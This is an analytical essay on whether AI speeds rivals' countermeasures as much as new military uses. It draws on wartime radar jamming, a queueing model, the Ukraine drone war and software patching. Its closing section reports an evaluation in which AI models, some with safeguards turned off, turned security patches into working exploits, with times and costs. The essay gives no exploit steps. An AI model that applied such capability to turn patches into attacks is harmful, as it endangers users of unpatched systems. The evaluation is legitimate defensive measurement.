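# Whether AI speeds up rivals' copying and countermeasures as much as it speeds up new military uses

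## How a military advantage is gained and lost

Artificial intelligence (AI) may help an armed force find new ways to use the weapons, sensors and software it already has. It may also help opponents recognise, copy or counter those methods. Officials and scholars of military technology disagree about which task benefits more. If AI mostly speeds up the discovery of new methods, a modest lead in AI could grow into a large and lasting military lead. If it speeds up opponents' responses just as much, new advantages will appear more often and disappear sooner. Evidence comes from the history of military innovation, from computer security, where attackers and defenders both use AI, and from the war in Ukraine, where each side keeps changing its drones and jamming to defeat the other's.

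The leader is the side that first brings a new method into service, and the rival is the side that has to respond. A force can be the leader in one method and the rival in the next.

### Capabilities and their uses

An operational use is a way of employing a capability to get a military or intelligence result, and the owner of a capability does not always find its best use. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but, as the world's best battleship navy, valued it mainly as a base for the battleships' spotter aircraft. The American and Japanese navies, which had invested less in battleships, used the same kind of ship as a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. Railways, rifles and the telegraph reached European countries at about the same time in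 the mid-19th century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to project power quickly. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, and Horowitz attributes Germany's advantage that year to a new concept of operations.

Exploitation consists of finding a new military use and then fielding it. Fielding means getting the change into working service across a force, which requires production, installation and training, and it can take far longer than finding the use. The uses of aircraft carriers had been well known since the Second World War, but Horowitz noted in 2018 that the Chinese navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent, and that the Soviet Union had tried for decades and failed.

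AI speeds up some of these steps more than others. It can save the most time on proposing uses, working through the physics, writing software and sifting intelligence, because that work is done largely on computers. It can save some time on trials, because a simulation can replace part of them, but a force still has to fly aircraft past real radars. Factories and training schools change more slowly. The main exception is a use that consists entirely of software, which a force can load onto equipment it already has. The rival has to notice that something has changed, work out what it is, design a reply and field it. A rival with good AI can therefore hope to save time in much the same places as the leader.

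### Three ways an advantage ends

A military advantage begins when one side first uses a new capability and ends when its rival has fielded something that cancels the benefit. The time between the two is the advantage's lifespan.

The rival may copy the leader by adopting the same operational use. Copying removes the leader's edge without restoring the earlier situation. In Horowitz's account, the machine gun favoured the attacker when only one side had it. Once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War.

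Instead of copying a new military use, the rival may field a countermeasure, a change that removes most of the use's effect. The rival does not need to be able to copy the use to counter it. For example, a country that cannot build a stealth aircraft may still be able to build a radar that detects one.

Independent rediscovery happens when a rival finds the same use without having seen the leader employ it. This can happen while the leader is still keeping the use in reserve, and the leader may never learn of it. Rediscovery gives the rival a head start on a copy or a countermeasure, or the chance to strike first, but it does not by itself cancel the leader's advantage.

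### Window and Düppel

All three happened with one simple device, the foil strips that air forces dropped to confuse radar in the Second World War. A metal strip about half as long as a radar's wavelength strongly reflects that radar's signal. A bundle of strips thrown from an aircraft spreads into a slowly falling cloud, which appears on the radar screen as another aircraft. The British called the strips Window, the Germans called them Düppel, and the Americans called them chaff.

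German defences against British night bombers were highly vulnerable to radar-reflecting strips dropped from aircraft. A ground radar, Würzburg, directed the guns and searchlights. A larger version guided night fighters towards bombers one at a time, and the fighters carried their own small radar, Lichtenstein, for the final approach. According to O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, Würzburg worked at a wavelength of 53.5 centimetres and Lichtenstein at 61, so strips of a single length, about 27 centimetres, would degrade both.

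Several countries had the idea of using foil to jam radar well before anyone used it over Germany. *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA* (Price, 1985), a doctoral thesis based on archives and interviews with participants, describes tests in Germany, Britain and the United States in 1942. The Germans developed the method independently, but the head of the American radar-jamming laboratory had heard of it on a visit to England. *Düppel considerations*, a web article that summarises a German document from about December 1943, dates a conference of professors on the threat from foil to 19 January 1942. Japan's navy also developed its own version.

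The tests showed that foil was devastating against precision radars, and all three governments responded by keeping it secret. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force (the Luftwaffe), banned further testing. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, let British tests continue under strict secrecy. The US Navy halted the American trials and, according to Price, posted armed marines around the test aircraft. Britain and Germany each feared that the enemy would use foil against their own radar, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*. Jack Furner, a bomber navigator at the time, recounted the British debate in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). Fighter Command objected to using foil until it had evidence that a revised radar for its night fighters could tell aircraft from foil, so Britain held the weapon back until it had a countermeasure. The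 Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison, also argued against using it, and the invasion of Sicily caused further delay.

Just after midnight on 25 July 1943, 746 British bombers on their way to Hamburg began dropping 92 million radar-reflecting strips, called Window. O'Dell writes that the echoes resembled those of 11,000 aircraft. Searchlights wandered, guns fired unaimed barrages, and ground controllers could no longer direct their fighters. Bomber Command lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5 per cent of the force. O'Dell compares this with the 7.2 per cent lost on a raid against the same city in similar weather a year earlier. That comparison somewhat overstates Window's effect, since Furner put the average loss in mid-1943 at about 5 per cent, but the loss rate still fell about 70 per cent from that average.

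The advantage from foil did not last. Three more Hamburg raids followed within ten days, and Bomber Command lost 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 per cent of the attacking force. A thunderstorm wrecked the last raid, so German recovery may not explain all of its losses. The quickest part of the recovery was a change of method that needed little new equipment. The old system had used radar to steer each fighter to a particular bomber inside a fixed box of airspace. Foil hid the individual bombers but marked the route of the whole stream. Controllers now broadcast a running commentary on the stream's position and left the fighters to find their own targets in it. In one version, Wild Boar, single-engined fighters attacked over the target by the light of fires and searchlights. Major Hajo Herrmann had proposed this to Göring on 27 June, according to the history website Weapons and Warfare. If the date is right,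 part of the countermeasure existed four weeks before the British first used foil. In another version, Tame Boar, twin-engined fighters joined the bomber stream along its entire route. The Luftwaffe first used Tame Boar in strength on the night of 17 August, 24 days after the first Hamburg raid, and Bomber Command lost 7 per cent of the attacking force.

New equipment took longer. Engineers modified the Würzburg radar to distinguish fast-moving aircraft from nearly stationary foil by the Doppler effect, the shift in an echo's frequency caused by motion. They demonstrated this modification, Würzlaus, on 10 August. Price found that by November it was in large-scale use with a second device that let operators hear the flicker of propellers in an echo, although dense foil could still swamp both. By early 1944 most night fighters also had a new radar, SN-2, which used frequencies that the existing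 foil strips did not affect.

The sources disagree on how prepared the Germans were. O'Dell writes that Göring's ban extended to research on countermeasures. But according to the chronology in *Düppel considerations*, the German air ministry called for such research in October 1942, and a test station recommended studying the Doppler method in January 1943. The chronology is easier to believe, because engineers starting from nothing could hardly have had Würzlaus ready to show sixteen days after Hamburg. Although the Germans were still surprised, their rediscovery of the foil shortened their recovery.

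British bomber losses over Germany rose to 6.3 per cent in January 1944, partly because Window, the foil strips dropped to confuse German radar, had become less effective. The Germans had also learned to track bombers by the transmissions of the bombers' own radars. Window worked against the fighters for only weeks, but it worked against radar-guided guns for much longer. On a night in March 1944 when strong winds scattered both the strips and the bombers, those guns accounted for 50 of the 72 aircraft lost.

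Copying was the fastest response and the least effective. Price dates the first German use of Düppel, foil strips cut to match Allied radars, to the first week of August 1943, in the Mediterranean. At Bizerte in Tunisia that September, the strips almost blinded the American searchlight radars along the coast, while those further inland had little trouble. The Luftwaffe rarely sent more than twenty bombers at a time, too few to lay foil as densely as the Allies did, and Allied night fighters kept shooting them down. Those in London who had feared imitation correctly judged how soon it would come but overestimated what a weakened bomber force could do with it.

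Sir Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, wrote in his official despatch, reprinted in the Royal Air Force Historical Society journal, that across the bombing campaign losses fell sharply as each jamming device came in, then rose as the Germans found an antidote. The cycle ended in September 1944, when the Allied advance across France and Belgium broke up the German defences just as the jamming effort reached its full strength.

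### The question, and two expectations

The Germans had known about foil for at least a year, so lack of the idea did not slow them down. They needed time to redesign and refit radars, produce SN-2 and reorganise the control of fighters, and a shortage of bombers limited their own use of foil. An AI system that could have invented Düppel in an afternoon would have changed little, but one that could have designed Würzlaus in a week, or worked out the running commentary before Hamburg, might have spared many German fighters wasted nights, provided that commanders had let anyone work on the problem.

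The question is whether AI shortens the rival's response as much as it shortens the leader's search. The search starts when the leader begins looking for a new military use and ends when it has a workable one. The response starts when the leader first employs that use and ends when the rival has a copy or a countermeasure in service, so it includes the time needed for fielding. The answer may well be different for a software change than for a change that requires new radars.

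Some people expect the country that leads in AI to pull further ahead. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said of AI: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." China's national AI strategy of the same year aimed to build a first-mover advantage. The strongest version of this view is that even a small lead is enough, because the leader can use AI to improve its AI and so widen the gap. Horowitz thought it possible but unlikely that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to solve a broad range of problems) would lock in its military or economic leadership, because others could no longer adopt the technology or would gain little by doing so.

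Horowitz made his argument about narrow AI, systems built for a single task, before today's general-purpose models existed. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, an enabling technology with many applications. He expected military applications to spread quickly if commercial demand kept driving AI's development and if the algorithms that armed forces wanted stayed close to civilian ones. Companies in many countries would have a profit motive to copy one another. Researchers were publishing their methods, and some firms were giving away their tools, as Google did with its machine-learning software TensorFlow in 2015. A finished algorithm is also software, which takes far less computing power to run than to create. Under these conditions, the innovator's advantage lasts for less time, and a rival close behind can become a "fast follower". Armed forces would then differ in how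 well they organised themselves to use the same technology.

Horowitz also described conditions that would make military AI harder to copy. Some of the most important military applications might have no civilian counterpart, such as algorithms that coordinate a whole battle at machine speed. Battlefield systems need protection against jamming and deception that commercial products don't, and they may depend on classified components. Most countries might be unable to afford the computing needed to create the best algorithms. A rival would then have to steal the technology, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb, or work it out from what it could observe, and the first country to adopt an application could keep a substantial advantage. Even then, Horowitz expected competition to concentrate among the leading military powers, with the United States, China and Russia still able to overtake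 one another.

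## The arithmetic of faster search and faster response

A simple model helps show what happens when AI speeds up the leader, the rival or both. Its figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose the leader fields one new operational use every S weeks, and each use gives it an advantage that lasts W weeks. W is the total time a rival takes to notice the use and field a copy or countermeasure.

### How many advantages the leader has at once

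If the leader finds a new use every S weeks and each advantage lasts W weeks, the leader has an average of W/S advantages at any one time. With a new use every 24 weeks and a lifespan of 48 weeks, for example, it has an average of two.

The formula comes from Little's law, a theorem about queues that the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. It applies to anything that arrives, stays for a while and leaves. The average number of items present (L) equals their average arrival rate (λ) multiplied by the average time each one stays (W), or L = λW. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a woman who buys 96 bottles of wine a year and has 160 in her cellar on average. She can work out that a bottle stays there for an average of 160/96 years, or about 20 months, without recording when she drinks each one. In the military model the items are advantages. One arrives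 every S weeks, so λ is 1/S and L is W/S.

A numerical example can illustrate the proof in Little (2011), *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*. Suppose the leader fields 20 new uses over 480 weeks, and each lasts 48 weeks and ends within that period. Together they provide 960 weeks of advantage. Dividing 960 by the 20 uses gives the average lifespan, 48 weeks. Dividing 960 by the 480 weeks gives the average number live at once, which is 2. Because both averages come from the same total, the average number live at once equals the rate of new uses (20 per 480 weeks) times their average lifespan.

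Now suppose that AI makes both sides four times as fast at everything. The leader fields a new use every 6 weeks and the rival answers each one in 12, so the leader still has two live advantages on average. But the leader fields almost nine new uses a year instead of about two, and both sides have to retrain their troops far more often.

If only the leader speeds up, S falls to 6 while W stays at 48, and the leader has eight live advantages on average. If only the rival speeds up, S stays at 24 while W falls to 12, and the average is one half. In that case the leader has an advantage for 12 weeks, loses it, and waits another 12 weeks for the next.

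A rival can limit the damage without exactly matching the leader's AI. If the leader becomes four times as fast and the rival three times as fast, the leader's average number of live advantages rises from two to about 2.7. That is much closer to the two it would have against a rival with equal AI than to the eight it would have against a rival with no AI.

When W is larger than S, a leader that fields new uses at regular intervals always has at least one advantage, because each new one arrives before the last expires. Google once stayed ahead of its competitors this way, according to *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026). In 2003 the company unveiled a system for storing and analysing data on a previously impossible scale. Competitors had nothing like it until programmers released Hadoop, an open-source equivalent, and by then Google had moved on to the next generation of its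 own technology.

The economist Paul Krugman published a similar model of trade in 1979. The University of Verona's *The Krugman model with product innovation* describes one country that invents new goods and makes them until they become old, after which a follower country makes and exports them. The innovator's workers earn higher wages as long as new goods keep coming. In the long run, the ratio of new goods to old ones equals the rate of invention divided by the rate at which the follower takes goods over. Doubling both rates therefore changes neither the ratio nor the innovator's lead.

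### When AI speeds up thinking but not fielding

AI saves more time on thinking than on fielding, so the two need separate figures. Suppose AI makes thinking four times as fast but doesn't speed up fielding. The result then depends on how much of each side's time goes to thinking and how much to fielding, even if the totals still start at 24 and 48 weeks.

| Kind of use | Leader's weeks per new use (thinking + fielding) | Rival's weeks per answer (thinking + fielding) | Live advantages |
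|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to field, hard to refit against: before AI | 20 + 4 = 24 | 24 + 24 = 48 | 2 |
| The same, with AI | 5 + 4 = 9 | 6 + 24 = 30 | 3.3 |
| Hard to field, easy to answer once understood: before AI | 4 + 20 = 24 | 44 + 4 = 48 | 2 |
| The same, with AI | 1 + 20 = 21 | 11 + 4 = 15 | 0.7 |

The upper half of the table covers a leader that changes the software in equipment it already owns, while its rival has to refit hardware. The lower half covers a leader that has to build something new, while its rival can respond by changing tactics. Both sides have equally good AI in every row, but the leader gains in the first case and loses in the second.

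The number of live advantages rises if thinking takes up a larger share of the leader's time than of the rival's, and falls if it takes up a smaller share. When a use is easy to field, thinking is 83 per cent of the leader's work and 50 per cent of the rival's. When it is hard to field, the shares are 17 and 92 per cent. Better AI pushes each result further in the same direction, up to a limit set by fielding time. If thinking took no time, fielding would still take the leader 4 weeks and the rival 24 in the easy case, which gives an average of 6 live advantages. In the hard case it would take them 20 and 4 weeks, which gives an average of 0.2.

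In the German response to Window, the running commentary took mostly thinking, while the SN-2 radar also took a good deal of fielding.

Some new uses require few new ideas from the leader. Grossman and Goldman describe how Ukraine reduced the effect of Russian jamming on its remotely piloted drones. The pilot flies the drone to a point outside the jammers' range, then hands control to software that locks onto a patch of pixels in the camera image and steers towards it. The technique had been available in expensive weapons since the 1970s, and the American company Auterion and the Ukrainian firm Vyriy Drone brought it to mass-produced ones. An AI system that was good only at proposing ideas would have saved little time, because the idea was about fifty years old.

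Testing can count as either fielding or thinking, depending on how it is done. In *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, a 2026 episode of the podcast From the Crow's Nest, Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, argued that generating ideas faster is of no use if they then wait for a slot at a test range. He wanted the Pentagon to do much more of its testing in simulation. In the model, that turns weeks of fielding into weeks of thinking, which AI can shorten. Suppose that, for the easy-to-field use in the table, 12 of the rival's 24 weeks of fielding are range trials that a simulation could replace. With AI, the rival's answer then takes 21 weeks instead of 30, and the leader's average falls from 3.3 live advantages to 2.3. A simulation only helps if it resembles the real opponent, and a force that trusts a poor one will field answers that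 don't work.

The leader can also reduce S in a way that the rival cannot copy so easily. The table treats the leader as one team that finishes fielding each use before it looks for the next. If the team instead starts its next search while factories and training schools are still fielding the last use, the interval between new uses shrinks to the length of the slower stage. For the easy-to-field use with AI, the interval falls from 9 weeks to 5, and the average rises from 3.3 to 6. A second team would halve that interval, provided that fielding could keep up. The rival can also add teams, but this speeds up any single answer much less, because designers cannot finish before someone has noticed and understood the problem. Extra teams mainly keep the rival's answers from queueing behind one another.

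### Lifespan and the time to a lasting result

The number of live advantages measures how far ahead the leader is on an average day, but not whether the leader can win anything with that lead. To win something with it, the leader has to hold an advantage long enough to achieve something the rival cannot later undo, such as destroying an air force or capturing a capital. If this takes time T, an advantage is decisive when W is greater than T and the result settles the contest.

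Suppose the job takes T = 30 weeks. Before AI, an advantage lasts 48 weeks, which leaves 18 weeks to spare. If AI makes both sides four times as fast, an advantage lasts only 12 weeks. The leader still has two live advantages on average, but each now ends before the job is half done. If only the leader has AI, its advantages still last 48 weeks and it has four times as many.

Equal acceleration therefore reduces the leader's chance of a decisive result, even though the leader stays just as far ahead, unless T shrinks too. In this example T would have to fall from 30 weeks to less than 12, a cut of more than 60 per cent. That is conceivable where the lasting result is digital, such as stealing secrets, which can take hours, but harder to imagine where the result depends on moving an army across a country or wearing down an industry.

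The two measures can also move in opposite directions. For the easy-to-field use in the table, AI raised the leader's average number of live advantages from 2 to 3.3 but cut their lifespan from 48 weeks to 30, so each one now ends just as it would have produced a benefit. A government that counted only its live advantages would think its position had improved.

W is an average, however, and some advantages last much longer. Suppose the rival has the same chance of completing its answer in every week, however long it has already worked on it. About 54 per cent of advantages then outlast 30 weeks if the average lifespan is 48 weeks, but only about 8 per cent do if the average is 12. Because the leader also fields almost nine uses a year instead of about two, the number that outlast 30 weeks falls from about 1.2 a year to about 0.7. That loss is substantial, but smaller than the fourfold drop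 in average lifespan would suggest. The leader would not know in advance which uses would last, and might not commit its forces in time to benefit.

### Where the assumptions fail

The model treats every advantage as independent, but in practice one response may cancel several at once. Suppose only the leader has AI, and it fields a new use every 6 weeks while the rival needs 48 weeks to respond. If each use needs a separate response, the leader holds eight advantages at a time. But if all eight exploit one weakness, such as a radar that cannot tell foil from aircraft, one fix ends them all. The leader's total then climbs from one to eight over 48 weeks before collapsing, for an average of 4.5. If AI generates many variations on one idea, counting the variations will overstate their value.

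The model keeps W at 48 weeks however many uses the rival faces, which assumes that the rival always has enough engineers to work on all of them. If it can work on only two at a time, it completes an answer every 24 weeks on average, while the leader adds a use every 6. The backlog then grows by one use every 8 weeks, and each new use waits longer than the last before anyone starts on it. A leader that adds uses fast enough could overwhelm a rival that would have coped with any one of them. If AI can do the work of scarce specialists, it may help the rival most by preventing this backlog.

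Little's law holds even when rates vary. Little uses the example of a supermarket that opens and closes empty. Shoppers arrive in bursts and some stay much longer than others, but the law is exact over the whole day. He points out that it is exact only as a measurement of what has already happened. Using W/S to predict the future requires the rates to become steady, which may not happen while AI is improving.

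Suppose the leader immediately becomes four times as fast, and the rival gets equally good AI 26 weeks later. By then, the leader's average has risen from two live advantages to a little over five. The rival then works through its backlog at the new speed, and the average returns to two within another 12 weeks. The leader's gain is temporary, and its value depends on whether the leader acts during those months. It is harder to work out how much a fixed lead is worth when AI itself keeps accelerating.

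Peaks can also rise above an average. Little and Graves make this point about a maternity ward that holds 12.5 mothers on average but needs more than 13 beds. A leader can create a peak by saving up new uses and releasing them together. If it releases four every 96 weeks, and each lasts 48 weeks, the long-run average is still two, but the leader has four advantages during the half of the time when it has chosen to fight and none during the other half. While the leader is saving them, the rival may discover some first.

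Countermeasures often remove only part of a new use's benefit. Window protected British bombers from radar-guided guns long after the German fighters had recovered. *Little's Law and Related Results* (Wolff 2011) covers an extension of Little's law, H = λG, that accounts for this. It multiplies the arrival rate (λ) by the average value of an item over its whole life (G) to get the average value at any moment (H), rather than the average number of items. Suppose a new use saves ten aircraft a week at first. After 12 weeks the rival's countermeasure removes 80 per cent of the benefit, and after another 36 weeks a better one removes the rest. The use saves 120 aircraft in the first phase and 72 in the second. If the leader fields one such use every 24 weeks, it saves an average of eight aircraft a week. Counting only the aircraft saved before the first countermeasure would give five.

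The model can err in the other direction when the rival responds by copying. It values a copied advantage at zero, but copying can leave the leader worse off than before, because the rival now uses the method against it. The leader may also have more to lose from that method than the rival did.

When a leader uses a method against one country, all the others watching can also start working to copy or counter it. *Fast Following* (Ryan, 2026) traces the spread of the Shahed-136, a cheap one-way attack drone that Iran designed and Russia developed further and produced in quantity. The United States reverse-engineered it, and American forces used their version, LUCAS, in combat against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran soon began striking cities and American bases around the Gulf with Shaheds. More than 200 Ukrainian specialists then went to the Middle East to help shoot them down, using interceptor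 drones and tactics Ukraine had developed during years of Russian bombardment. Because the Gulf states did not have to invent a defense, their W included little more than the time to bring in people and equipment.

Anyone who fills in the model with real data has to separate S from W, but the two are often mixed together. Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* explains that the rate of fatal insurgent attacks reflects both how quickly the insurgents learn and how well they stay ahead of the troops trying to stop them. A rising rate of successful attacks could mean that the attackers are finding new methods faster, that the defenders are responding more slowly, or both.

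### Faster adaptation against superior firepower

The model so far has covered one leader and one rival. In a long war both sides invent and both respond, and a force that is good at inventing may well be good at responding. *The Quick and the Dead*, by Clark, Crone and Patt, published by the Hudson Institute in March 2026, bases a theory of victory on this idea. The three had worked with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and began by asking how Ukraine had held off a much larger army. Their main claim is that a force with weaker weapons can decisively defeat a stronger one if it changes faster from one engagement to the next.

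Clark and colleagues call the process "adaptation in contact". A force collects data from fighting and technical intelligence, and its engineers use the data to change tactics, software and weapon configurations. Before the enemy can react, the force installs the changes that pass their tests, and the next engagement produces new data. The speed that matters is how fast the whole force changes between battles, because a clever decision during a battle helps only the unit that made it, and an enemy countermeasure can undo it.

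Their main example is Ukraine's naval drones. Small teams of operators and engineers kept changing the boats' hulls, payloads and autonomy, using data from each attack. Ukraine used the boats to keep Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of open water and destroy ships inside defended ports, even though Russia could have countered any one of Ukraine's weapons given enough time.

Clark and colleagues describe a durable advantage as the ability to field the next change before the enemy has answered the last. In the model's terms, this means W is greater than S. Unlike the model, they have both sides adapting, so speed helps a side both field its own uses and answer the enemy's. Suppose two equal forces each field a new use every 24 weeks and take 48 weeks to answer the other's, so each has two live advantages at a time. If one side becomes twice as fast at both tasks, it fields a use every 12 weeks,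 and each still lasts 48, so it has four live advantages. The slower side still fields a use every 24 weeks, but each now lasts only 24, so it has one.

Whether four against one is enough to beat superior firepower depends on how much each advantage is worth. Clark and colleagues write in their executive summary that they demonstrate the claim analytically, but they do not state there how large a gap in firepower or speed they assume. Equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 give a rough idea of what it would take. In his model, each side destroys enemy forces at a rate that depends on how many weapons it has and how effective each one is. A side's strength is then the effectiveness of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number, so a force outnumbered two to one needs weapons four times as effective to draw level.

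Suppose each live advantage makes a side's weapons 10 per cent more effective. The side that adapts twice as fast leads by three advantages, so its weapons are about a third more effective than its opponent's, which is enough to make up for an enemy with 15 per cent more weapons. A side that adapts four times as fast would have eight live advantages against its opponent's average of one half, and could make up for an enemy with about 43 per cent more weapons. For a side that adapts only twice as fast to overcome odds of two to one, each advantage would have to add almost 60 per cent. The claim can therefore be true, but only if the gap in speed is large or each change is powerful. The weaker side must also survive until its changes are in service, and a stronger enemy has every reason to finish the war before then.

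*Beyond the Battlefield* (Dutta, 2026), a simulation of attacks on Ukraine's infrastructure, gives some support to the Hudson claim. Attackers strike targets such as power stations, some of which can take several hits before they fail, and defenders protect and repair them. After each round, both sides shift effort towards whatever worked. Over thousands of long runs, how fast a side adjusted mattered more than its initial strength. But the chances that an attack or a repair succeeds depend on fixed parameters, so both sides mostly learn where to direct their efforts. Little else in the model can change over time, so it is not very surprising that learning decides the outcome. Success in the model also means keeping infrastructure working or disabling it, which is very different from defeating an army.

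The Hudson report adds a benefit of speed that the W/S model leaves out. A leader that keeps changing can make useless any countermeasures a rival has prepared in advance. According to JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), an article on the same podcast interview, Clark believes that China has built its armed forces largely to counter the way the United States fought Iraq in 1991, with massed precision strikes guided by satellites. If American forces became less predictable, Chinese commanders could be less sure that their countermeasures would work, and perhaps less willing to attack Taiwan.

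Clark and colleagues' view of AI closely matches the calculation that separates thinking from fielding. They argue that in a force that cannot field changes quickly, AI merely "thinks smarter or faster inside the same bottlenecks". They propose what they call digital rails, which are channels that bring battlefield data to engineers at machine speed, simulations for testing changes, and secure links that deliver updates to the front within hours. They also want separate loops for different missions, so that the fast-changing ones do not have to wait for the slowest. These changes would reduce both the American S and the time American forces need to answer someone else's new use.

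Their claim that the first military to build such a system could gain a "potentially insurmountable advantage" is less convincing, because they also argue that the ingredients, including AI, cloud computing and digital manufacturing, are available worldwide. A rival can copy a way of organising adaptation just as it can copy a weapon, though it will probably take longer. If AI speeds up both sides equally once both have such a system, the ratio between them stays the same, whether it is four against one or two against two.

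In the interview with From the Crow's Nest, Clark attributed the stalemate in Ukraine partly to this kind of catching up. Ukraine survived by adapting faster, Clark said, but Russia had since learned to keep up, and shared technology now makes decisive results hard to achieve. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, had written in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces often innovate first, but that the Russians have become fast followers who pass lessons through their units and factories increasingly quickly (Ryan, 2025).

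Clark and colleagues compare today's digital technology to the railways and telegraphs that Prussia was the first to organise for war. Their example shows what a temporary lead in adaptation can achieve. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, and united Germany, before the other powers caught up. They eventually copied the Prussian system, and by 1914 they all had detailed plans for mobilising by rail.

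## Reconstructing a method from what its use reveals

The other powers could study Prussia's use of railways because Prussia had fought two wars using them where others could observe. Using a new method has effects that a rival can see, and it often leaves objects behind. Fixing a weakness also reveals information, because anyone who compares the system before and after the repair can see which part its owner was worried about. Interpreting this evidence takes up much of the time a rival spends working out its response.

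### From anomaly to copy

A rival that starts from observation has to notice an anomaly, isolate what changed, infer a method that would explain it, and reproduce that method to check the explanation.

The British use of foil strips against German radar at Hamburg in July 1943 left unusually good evidence of the method. The false aircraft on radar screens were obvious, and millions of the strips that produced them had fallen to the ground. A strip best reflects radio waves twice its own length, so measuring one with a ruler was enough to infer which wavelength the British were jamming. An engineer needed little more than foil and scissors to reproduce the method.

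Computer break-ins provide some of the best figures on how long it takes to notice an attack. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on investigations in 2025 by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, found that the median intruder had been inside a network for 14 days before anyone found out. The median for espionage was 122 days, and intrusions that used one stealthy backdoor lasted 393 days on average. Victims discovered only 52 per cent of intrusions themselves and learned of the rest from an outsider or the intruder. These figures measure how long an intruder went unnoticed, and the intruder may have used a well-known method, so they are only a rough guide to how long a new method stays hidden.

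Identifying what changed can be even harder. Many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover a long intrusion, they have lost the record of how it began. Some intruders also wipe the logs or disguise their changes to files. Although AI can read logs far faster than people can, that speed doesn't help when the relevant records are missing.

### What a software patch gives away

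A patch is a change to a program that repairs a flaw, and an exploit is attack code that uses one. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. An N-day is a flaw that the maker has disclosed or patched but that remains on every machine without the patch.

When a software maker releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, find what changed and work back to the flaw. The patch reveals that a flaw exists and where it is, but attackers still have to work out what the flaw is and produce an attack on it. Researchers can time both of these steps accurately. An attacker who works from a patch is copying, even if nobody has attacked the flaw before, because they are reusing someone else's discovery.

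Attackers can sometimes find a flaw from much less than a patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents could find a flaw in open-source software from a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. An attacker with the same information could have started well before the patch came out.

### Anthropic's test on 39 patches

In June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, measured how well those models could turn patches into exploits (*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). They used 18 patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs embedded in web pages, and 21 for the Windows kernel, the innermost part of the operating system.

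The models worked without internet access, using a command line and a text editor. For each Firefox patch, they received the source code changes, the name of the component, a severity rating, and the program from before and after the fix. The researchers withheld the security notice and the original bug report, and removed a test the maintainers had written for the flaw. Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code, so for Windows patches the models received the compiled program from before and after the patch, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short public notice. The models could test their work on a virtual machine running the unpatched version.

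Each model had three attempts at each patch. Its first task was to crash the unpatched program by triggering the flaw, which would show that the model had found the flaw and could reach it. Its second was to build a working exploit. On Firefox, the exploit had to read a secret file that should have been inaccessible. On Windows, it had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine (privilege escalation).

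The strongest model was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. Opus 4.8 did best among Anthropic's public models, which the researchers tested with safeguards turned off.

| Model | Firefox flaws triggered (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows flaws triggered (of 21) | Windows privilege escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

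Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, two other public models, each built one Firefox exploit. The older Opus 4.5 triggered just two of the Firefox flaws. No public model escalated privileges on Windows.

Mythos Preview triggered its first Firefox flaw in about 12 minutes and had triggered 13 within 40 minutes. It produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. On Windows, it triggered all 18 flaws within six hours at a total cost of about $2,200. The eight privilege escalations cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. These times count only the fastest of three attempts at each patch, and each patch was timed separately, so an attacker would have to run many attempts in parallel to match them.

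Opus 4.8 triggered about four-fifths as many flaws as Mythos Preview, but it built only a quarter as many Firefox exploits and completed no attack on Windows. Triggering a flaw tests whether a model understands it, and building an exploit tests whether the model can turn that understanding into a weapon. A rival needs both abilities to copy a method but may need only understanding to counter it. On this evidence, a rival with a second-best model is at much less of a disadvantage in understanding a method than in copying it. Opus 4.8 was less reliable at triggering flaws, however. In 50 attempts at each Firefox patch, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws every time, and Opus 4.8 was that consistent on only one.

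For comparison with human attackers, Xiao and colleagues cite older cases. The WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017, and a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks in 2023. A 2020 Mandiant analysis found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days. The comparison somewhat overstates the models' advantage, because the older delays include time people spent choosing targets, preparing attacks or doing something else. WannaCry's makers also used an exploit that others had stolen and published, so their 59 days do not measure how long it takes to develop an exploit from a patch. Giving human specialists the same 39 patches would have been a fairer test.

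Even so, a few hours is short compared with the time patches take to reach machines. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes a fix in its source code before shipping it to users, and the median wait for the patches in the study was 19 days. Mythos Preview could have had its first exploit ready 18 days before users could install the repaired version. Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of the devices in a fleet, and it doesn't force them to restart until day 11. Many organisations are slower. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*, a summary of Verizon's 2026 breach data, gives a median time to patch of 43 days.

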